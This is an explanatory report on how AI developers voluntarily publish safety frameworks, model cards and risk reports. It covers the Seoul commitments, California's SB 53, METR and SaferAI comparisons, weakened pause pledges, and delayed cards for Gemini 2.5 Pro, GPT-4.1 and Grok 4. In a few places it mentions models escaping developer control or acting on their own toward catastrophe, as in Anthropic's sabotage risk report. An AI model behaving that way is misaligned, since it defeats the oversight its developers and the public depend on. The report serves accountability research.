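# Voluntary public disclosure of AI developers' safety practices and how far it reaches across the industry

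## What do AI developers publish about safety, and when is it voluntary?

Companies that train large AI models test them before release. Some of the tests look for risks of severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or escaping its developer's control. The companies run most of the tests themselves and keep the results, so customers, researchers and legislators learn about them mainly from what the companies publish.

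AI developers vary widely in how much they publish about safety. Some frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the most capable level available) publish long reports on what could go wrong and what they are doing about it. Others release a model with a table of benchmark scores and almost nothing about safety. Much of what developers publish is voluntary disclosure, which means that no law requires it, whether or not the company has pledged to publish it.

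### The documents

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and respond to them. Most frameworks set thresholds, which means the company names a dangerous ability, promises to test for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, collects the main passages from these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For instance, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

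Companies can publish frameworks without launching a model, and they revise them often. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued nine versions of its own between September 2023 and July 2026. Anyone can read a framework and compare it with the last version, but it is harder to find out whether the company follows it. Outsiders knew of small lapses in the first year of Anthropic's framework because the company disclosed them in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026).

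A model card is a document about one model, published around the time of its release. A system card is a similar document about a product, which may combine a model with filters and other software. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a one- to two-page record of matters such as intended uses, test data, performance and ethical considerations. To reveal unequal performance, such as the failures of commercial face-recognition systems on darker-skinned women, the paper recommended that developers report results separately for different groups of people. One of its two sample cards described a model that detects smiles.

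Frontier developers have since added their safety tests to model cards, but the original design does not require this. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments, so a company can publish a standard model card without any. The company also writes the card itself. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

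Cards and risk reports usually include the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices with biological tasks, measured how well it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Outsiders can rerun the public questions, but the other results are difficult to check because they depend on the exact prompts, the scoring rules and how much effort the testers put into drawing out the model's abilities. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found that missing details of this kind repeatedly hindered verification. Some of these details would also be useful to an attacker, which limits what developers can safely publish.

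A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose at a given time. It covers test results, security, safeguards and the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months, regardless of its release schedule. Each report must give Anthropic's view of the risk that remains after safeguards and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It includes the unflattering disclosure that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor exchanges with its models over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters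 off*.

Outside reviewers can see material behind a risk report that the public cannot. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied non-public material about its February 2026 report. Anthropic had argued in that section that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR also issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Anthropic calls outside review an experiment, but its policy requires a full review when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and is too heavily redacted for a public reader to judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is that capable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company alongside its board, can also require an outside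 review of all or part of any report, though that review may stay private.

Some developers also publish a behaviour specification, which sets out how the company wants its model to act. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Such a document applies across models, and the company can revise it at any time. It is also the easiest of these documents for ordinary users to test, at least partly, because they can put the model in a situation the text covers and see what it does. They cannot see the training, however. Anthropic plans to search its internal development records for training data or processes that depart from the constitution, using AI for much of the reading.

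### A short chronology

- January 2019: Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The format later spread far beyond the large companies. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) is an analysis of 32,000 cards.
- July 2023: Seven American companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments, which included public reporting on their models' abilities and limits.
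- September 2023: Anthropic published the first safety framework. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, by the count in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later.
- October 2025: Anthropic released a trial version of a risk report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk of their company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible".
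- January 2026: California's SB 53 took effect. It was the first US state law to make frontier developers publish safety information.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrote its framework and published the first regular risk report under it.

### Three degrees of obligation

A company that publishes voluntarily can also stop publishing or change what it has promised. Anthropic's earlier framework committed it to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length, but nobody outside the company had the power to prevent it.

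A pledge to a government gives outsiders a public promise to hold the company to, though there is usually no penalty for breaking it. The pledge also may not require the company to disclose anything. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. President Trump called it morally binding. None of the four commitments, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes them, requires the companies to publish anything.

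Legal duty is the strongest of the three degrees, and safety frameworks passed through the other two before SB 53 required them. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and several companies began to publish their own voluntarily. The Seoul signatories then pledged to write them, and California made them compulsory for the largest developers. The legislature found that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of these developers reported consistently or sufficiently, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anthropic supported the law partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning these practices as competition grew.

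Anthropic files a new document under SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for that law and other regulations. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that may go further than the law or differ from it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the compliance framework as a weaker alternative, in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Readers now have to consult both documents to learn what Anthropic must do and what it merely intends to do.

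System cards have also gone from voluntary to partly required, but each remains a single document. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, to publish a "transparency report" with each new frontier model. A system card or model card counts if it contains the required information. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework and include in the report summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Everything else in the card is voluntary, so the same test results can be compulsory for one company and voluntary for another. California does not require any developer to publish a behaviour specification or a full risk report like Anthropic's.

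### What to count

How much of the industry discloses depends on what is counted. One measure is coverage of companies, the share of a stated group of developers for which a given document is public. This share varies greatly with the group chosen. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, which is a majority of the twenty that signed the Seoul commitments but a tiny fraction of all the organisations that release AI models.

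Coverage of models is the share of models in a stated group that have a given document. A company with an excellent framework can still release a model without a card, which would count as a success when measuring frameworks across companies and a failure when measuring cards across models. Unreleased models complicate the count further because companies normally publish cards at release, so a model used only in-house may have none. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Before the report came out, an outsider listing the company's models could easily have left it off.

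Disclosures also differ in depth, meaning how much of the relevant information they contain. Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in a standard form from what developers had reported about particular models. For a small version of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, they could list eleven capability benchmarks and 63 languages, but no safety evaluations or outside risk assessments. For a version of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, they found a single safety score and no outside assessment. Both models would count as documented under a measure that checks only whether the developer published results.

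The blank spaces mean that Dhar and colleagues found no safety tests by Alibaba to enter. The company may still have run some, since a test can leave no public trace for several reasons. Under SB 53, the largest developers send California's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the state exempts those summaries from its public-records law. Five companies have agreements under which a US government centre assesses their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Companies also redact what they publish. Anthropic allows itself to remove trade secrets, private information and anything that could help someone cause harm, though it promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

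SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, giving zero for any practice that a framework did not mention. Google DeepMind ranked below Meta and replied in July 2025 that the scores did not account for all of its safety efforts, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. That is probably true, and it would be true of most companies on the list. But SaferAI could hardly give credit for work it had no way to see, and customers and legislators usually can't see it either.

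## How many developers have published a safety framework, and what do the frameworks say?

Of the twenty companies that promised to publish a safety framework, twelve have done so, according to METR's register. Several of the twelve frameworks give little detail, and companies have weakened some of the more detailed ones since first publishing them.

### The promise made in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, at the summit they co-hosted in Seoul. According to the text archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to develop its most capable models responsibly and to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, in France. That summit opened in Paris on February 10, 2025, so the companies had a little under nine months.

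The signatories also agreed on what a framework should contain. They would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They would also describe what they would do if a model reached a threshold. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring its risk back below the threshold. The UK government made this promise one of the main points of its announcement.

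The commitments leave companies some room. A company can change its approach as the science develops if it tells the public and explains why. It can withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. The largest gap is the definition of frontier AI, which covers only general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory with weaker models could argue that it doesn't need a framework. That could apply to quite a few signatories. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades nine leading developers, and only seven of the twenty signatories are among them.

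Sixteen organisations signed in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined them by February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). These additions raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three.

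### Who has published

METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR (2025) had twelve. NVIDIA's was the last to be published. An early edition of METR's public register, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists eleven companies with a framework and includes NVIDIA among those without one. That edition also lists xAI's framework as a draft. xAI issued the final version on August 20, 2025, six months after the deadline.

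The count has stayed at twelve since then. A later edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists these two separately from the twelve, which seems right because the Seoul promise was for a framework focused on severe risks.

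SaferAI, a French nonprofit that scores frameworks, named the same six non-publishers in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute checked Mistral and Z.ai again, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, and found that neither had published a framework. Twelve therefore remains the best figure for late 2026, though it is more reliable for the largest developers than for the small ones, which fewer people check.

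| Company | Signed | Framework, with the latest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) |
| Google | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | May 2024 | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 (July 2025); Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (April 2026) |
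| xAI | May 2024 | Risk Management Framework (draft February 2025, final August 2025) |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| Naver | May 2024 | AI Safety Framework |
| G42 | May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Magic | February 2025 | AGI Readiness Policy |
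| NVIDIA | February 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |
| IBM | May 2024 | Summary of existing governance only |
| Samsung | May 2024 | Framework for on-device AI only |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None as of June 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | May 2024 | None as of June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None as of March 2026 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None as of March 2026 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | None as of March 2026 |
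| 01.AI | February 2025 | None as of March 2026 |

The Seoul signatories promised to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. The evidence on whether they have done so comes mostly from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented their frameworks, which means most of the policies and safeguards in them are in operation. It lists implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating is based on its own answer to the institute's survey, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it.

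### What share of the industry is that?

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories (60%) have published a safety framework, as have five of the nine developers (56%) in the Future of Life Institute's index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The two groups are quite different, so the similar percentages do little to confirm each other. The index leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and it includes DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed in Seoul. Small changes in which companies are counted can change the percentage considerably.

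| Group of developers | With a framework | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Signatories, if IBM's and Samsung's documents counted | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| The original signatories of May 2024 | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| All signatories | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| The Future of Life Institute's nine | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| On either list | 12 of 22 | 55% |
| On either list, plus ten other developers without a framework | 12 of 32 | 38% |

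Counting non-signatories that have no framework lowers the share of developers with one. Adding four of them to the twenty signatories would bring it to 50%, and adding a hundred would bring it to 10%. Thousands of organisations release models of some kind, so including them could make the percentage tiny. That figure would not mean much, because most of those organisations adapt other people's models or build small ones that could not cause a catastrophe.

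If the concern is severe risk, it makes sense to count only the companies whose models are capable enough to pose it. The Future of Life Institute's group comes closer to this than the Seoul list because the institute chose its nine companies partly from a public ranking of models. But it kept DeepSeek for one more round, although the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. Without DeepSeek, the share would be five of eight, or 63%. With groups this small, including or excluding one borderline company changes the share by several percentage points.

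A simple count also gives a company with a few thousand users the same weight as one with hundreds of millions. Weighting by use would instead measure the share of all AI use that goes to companies with a framework. For example, if each of the five publishers in the index had four times as many users as each of the four non-publishers, coverage would be 20 parts in 24, or 83%. If each non-publisher had four times as many users as each publisher, coverage would be 5 parts in 21, or 24%.

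The first of these invented cases is probably closer to the truth for chatbots in America and Europe. The second could be closer for businesses that build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral release models this way, and nobody can count how often people run a downloaded model on their own machines. A single weighted figure for the whole industry would therefore depend heavily on guesses.

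The signatories are also a self-selected sample. A company that did not intend to publish a framework could decline to sign and avoid being accused of breaking a promise. The 60% is therefore the rate among companies that had said they would publish, and it is probably higher than the rate among comparable companies that had not. Eight of the twenty signatories, or 40%, have not published the framework they promised.

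Nor did the promise produce all twelve frameworks. Anthropic had published its own eight months before the Seoul summit.

### What the twelve frameworks contain

A count of published frameworks includes detailed plans and vague statements alike. METR's December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* takes a first step towards separating them by recording which of nine elements are present in each of the twelve frameworks.

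| Element | Frameworks that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 | None |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
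| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Every company promised to apply safeguards, assign responsibility and revise its framework from time to time. These three elements are also the easiest to promise. Companies more often left out the elements that would make them test harder or stop work. The rarest is a commitment to draw out a model's full ability during testing. This commitment matters because a company that tests carelessly may never discover that its model has crossed a threshold, and then none of the promised safeguards would apply.

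Only six of the twenty Seoul signatories (30%) have frameworks that contain all nine elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine (45%) have frameworks that include capability thresholds, a milder test based on the signatories' specific promise to set thresholds for severe risk. By METR's reading, Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA published frameworks without one of the main things they had agreed to include.

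METR recorded whether a framework included each element but did not grade its quality, so even a sketchy threshold counts. Magic, a Californian start-up that builds coding models, described capability levels it called illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests for them before releasing its frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic had tests in use, but all three companies get the same entry for capability thresholds.

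The frameworks also differ in the dangers they cover. All except Cohere's include biological or chemical weapons. Only six (those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI) include the automation of AI research, which could speed up the development of still more dangerous models. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, wrote about malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are serious harms but mostly different from the catastrophes that the other frameworks address.

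Even when two companies name the same danger, it can be hard to tell whose threshold is stricter. G42 asks whether a model could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework referred to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind asks whether "low to medium resourced actors" gain enough help in its reference scenarios to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A single test result could meet one of these thresholds but not the others.

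Companies also disagree about how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI referred to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's framework for complying with new laws uses more than fifty deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage.

### How detailed the frameworks are

SaferAI went further than METR by grading how thoroughly each framework deals with each point. Its March 2026 results cover the same twelve companies and are based on 65 criteria it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

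SaferAI gave 10% for only acknowledging a criterion and 100% for addressing it in an exemplary way, with steps at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in between. It gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%. No company reached 50% in any of the four groups.

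SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The summary of the results gives 54%, but the detailed results give 51%. The best practices in the four groups score 47%, 28%, 54% and 75%, which average 51%, so the lower figure looks correct. The results also give two governance scores for Google DeepMind, 11% and 12%, and two for G42, 38% and 42%. A one-point lead, such as Anthropic's over OpenAI or Meta's over Google DeepMind, is therefore too small to be meaningful.

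Either figure, 51% or 54%, is roughly three times the median. A typical company could write a far stronger framework by copying passages that its competitors have already published. This is especially true of governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. Companies in other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so AI developers have plenty of examples to follow.

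Risk analysis is harder to fix by copying, because a company that adopted the best existing practices would still score only 28%. No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantifying their thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would be meaningful. OpenAI is a partial exception, because one of its thresholds is specific enough that an outsider could at least argue about whether a model had reached it. The model would have to be capable of producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and of keeping this up for several months.

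The criterion most relevant to disclosure is the sharing of evaluation results, on which scores range from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored 77% because it committed to give summaries to the public and its staff, to inform its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to notify the government when a model needed stronger protection. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it said only that it aimed to inform the authorities when a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety. It did not commit to publishing results.

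These scores measure promises, and a company may publish more than it has promised. Google DeepMind, for example, does report test results in its model cards. But a company that has promised nothing can leave out embarrassing results without breaking its word. All twelve companies scored zero on the part of the criterion that covers committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

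SaferAI deliberately chose an aspirational standard and accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so 18% doesn't mean that the typical company does 18% of what safety requires. The scores also leave out whatever a company does without writing it down, and its lawyers may prefer a short framework because a detailed public commitment gives other people something to sue over.

The opposite error is also possible, because ambitious promises are easier to make when a company's models are too weak to trigger them. Companies outside the five that SaferAI regarded as the leaders in capability got the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. G42, the Abu Dhabi company in third place, scored 90% for both its commitment to outside audits and its risk committee. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about this result. On the whole, the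 scores fairly reflect how much an outsider could hold each company to, but they are a poor guide to how safe its models are.

### Revisions that weakened the frameworks

A framework still counts as published after a company rewrites it, so the total can stay at twelve even if companies weaken their commitments considerably. SaferAI found such weakening in 2025, when two companies revised their frameworks while it was still scoring them.

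xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version of August, xAI wrote that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications, and the commitment to outside testing of safeguards was gone. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately also became something xAI may do. The draft had set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, which xAI removed. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, a model that, according to SaferAI, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

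Google DeepMind made smaller changes in the same direction between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. One threshold in version 2.0 covered models that could substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 kept "substantially" but dropped the number. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function". The new version also allowed Google DeepMind to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond that of models competitors had already released.

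The most important retreat is from pledges by developers to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned such pledges. They are half of the eight companies that METR had credited with conditions for halting development. OpenAI made its change in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added its clause about competitors later that year. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Meta issued its new framework in April 2026.

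Anthropic's change drew the most criticism, partly because its promise had been the best known. The company replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. One of the institute's reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

Anthropic explained publicly that it could not commit to the most demanding safeguards alone. The other companies' reasons are less clear. The Future of Life Institute notes that some of the four cited the conduct of competitors. SaferAI found that neither xAI nor Google DeepMind published a change log or an explanation with its 2025 revision, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had learned something or lowered its standards.

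The argument about competitors deserves to be taken seriously, because a company that pauses alone may lose its customers and influence while the dangerous technology arrives at about the same time. Anthropic had already made the argument in version 2.2 of its policy, where it said it might lower its own required safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without proper ones, since Anthropic's model would then add little risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made the related point that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals keep weaker ones.

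This reasoning becomes a problem when every company adopts it. Suppose two developers each promise strict safeguards unless the other drops theirs. If one slips, through carelessness or bad luck, the other is free to relax too, and a third can then cite both to justify relaxing its own. The institute's reviewers feared this kind of race to the bottom. Much depends on whether one developer pausing alone would change how others behave, and there is little evidence either way because no leading developer has paused for long.

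A conditional promise to pause is also harder for outsiders to check. To tell whether a company had broken an unconditional promise, they would need to know what its model could do and whether work had continued. For a conditional promise, they also need to know how good competitors' safeguards are and how the company judged them, and much of that information is private.

Some of the same revisions strengthened the frameworks in other ways. Meta's April 2026 framework covers loss of control over a model, a risk METR had not found in the earlier version, and describes in more detail how the company identifies threats. Meta also promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave and tests of whether they do. Google DeepMind's current framework extends to risks from models that it uses only internally.

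The Seoul commitments allow such changes if the company announces them and explains why. Anthropic did both in February 2026, though its change weakened one of the central promises made in Seoul. METR keeps the old versions of the policy in its register, so anyone can trace how Anthropic moved away from that promise.

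## How regularly are evaluation results published with new models?

Outsiders learn what a company's tests found mainly from the card or report that accompanies each model. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published some results from dangerous-capability evaluations of their flagship models. Publication was less regular in 2025, when Google and xAI each released a leading model weeks before publishing its safety document, and OpenAI released one without a system card.

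### Late and missing documents in 2025

| Developer | Model | Released | First safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks after release |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | April 2025 | April 2025 (a brief card) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | With the release |
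| xAI | Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 |

Most of these releases drew complaints, so the table can't show how often companies were late in general. Anthropic is missing because the complaints were about the other four companies. The last date is slightly uncertain because xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives August 20 as the date it was "last updated", and xAI may have posted a first version somewhat earlier.

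### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, and said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On April 2 a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Critics thought the delay broke several pledges, including one Google made at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report with safety evaluations for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art.

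Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which was six pages long, on April 16, three weeks after it released the model. Google said in it that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had adopted a policy of holding back the results until all its users had the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called any suggestion it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

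Bankston's second explanation has some support. Gülen (2025) noted in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, and it was still calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview.

By May 9 Google had added the dangerous-capability results to the card. It published them between three and seven weeks after people began using the model. The model had not reached any of the "critical capability levels" at which Google's framework calls for stronger safeguards, but it had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, an early warning that Google sets well below the critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

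Google also explained in the card why it thought going ahead was safe. It runs these evaluations at regular intervals and whenever capabilities increase exceptionally. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that its next models won't reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Google was therefore confident about Gemini 2.5 based on the results for 2.0. This is a reasonable way to schedule expensive tests, but it depends on fairly smooth progress, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the results promptly.

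The dispute continued after Google published a longer report in late June. In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked it to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to name the outside organisations that test each release. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In April, Google had left the question of outside testers unanswered.

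### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for developers on April 14, 2025, and said it outperformed some of the company's existing models, particularly at programming. It did not publish a system card because, a spokesperson said, GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (quoted by AllSides, 2025). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. It released those two models two days after GPT-4.1, with a safety report.

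In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI cited two documents when asked about its policy. Its framework gives priority to any release with "a plausible chance" of reaching a risk threshold that existing safeguards don't address. A 2023 post on its voluntary commitments limited those commitments to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. On that reading, a company can release any number of models that only match its competitors' without having to report on them.

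The explanation is partly persuasive, because a weaker model probably adds little risk of catastrophe if OpenAI has already tested and documented a stronger one. But OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model that had shown certain risks below the company's threshold. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and made a smaller version available to everyone.

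SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, set up a financial-advice chatbot with eleven security rules and ran its own tests using more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. These results are useful to a bank but help little in assessing biological weapons or other severe risks. SplxAI had also written its original instructions for GPT-4o, and it got better results from GPT-4.1 with new ones, which took four to five hours to write.

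Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thought people could reasonably disagree about whether a model like GPT-4.1 needed testing, but he complained that OpenAI had backed away from an earlier commitment without saying so clearly.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, a date given in Microsoft's *Grok 4* catalogue entry. Eight days later there was still no system card, and xAI had not answered questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations but gave no results, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

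Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's release of Grok 4 without a system card "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticised it, and noted that publishing such cards was customary at other companies, according to Futurism. Both men worked for competitors, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier. Still, users had found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, a problem xAI had not documented. xAI acknowledged this, changed the model's instructions and published the details.

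The card that xAI eventually published has the same date as the final version of its safety framework. Since then, xAI has documented its models more regularly, with cards for Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November, and at least four more in 2026. *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, and five days later xAI posted a revision with a list of changes, including corrected results on a hacking test and a self-harm test. It had not provided such a list when it revised its safety framework a year earlier.

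### Reasons for leaving results out

Google's reason for the delay was that the model was still a preview. Previews do change, and a long report could be out of date by the final version, but a preview that anyone can use can still cause harm. Google's May 9 card, which covers two versions of the model, also suggests a practical way to handle changes between versions. Google repeated only some of the cyber tests on the newer version and relied on the earlier version's results for the rest of the dangerous-capability evaluations.

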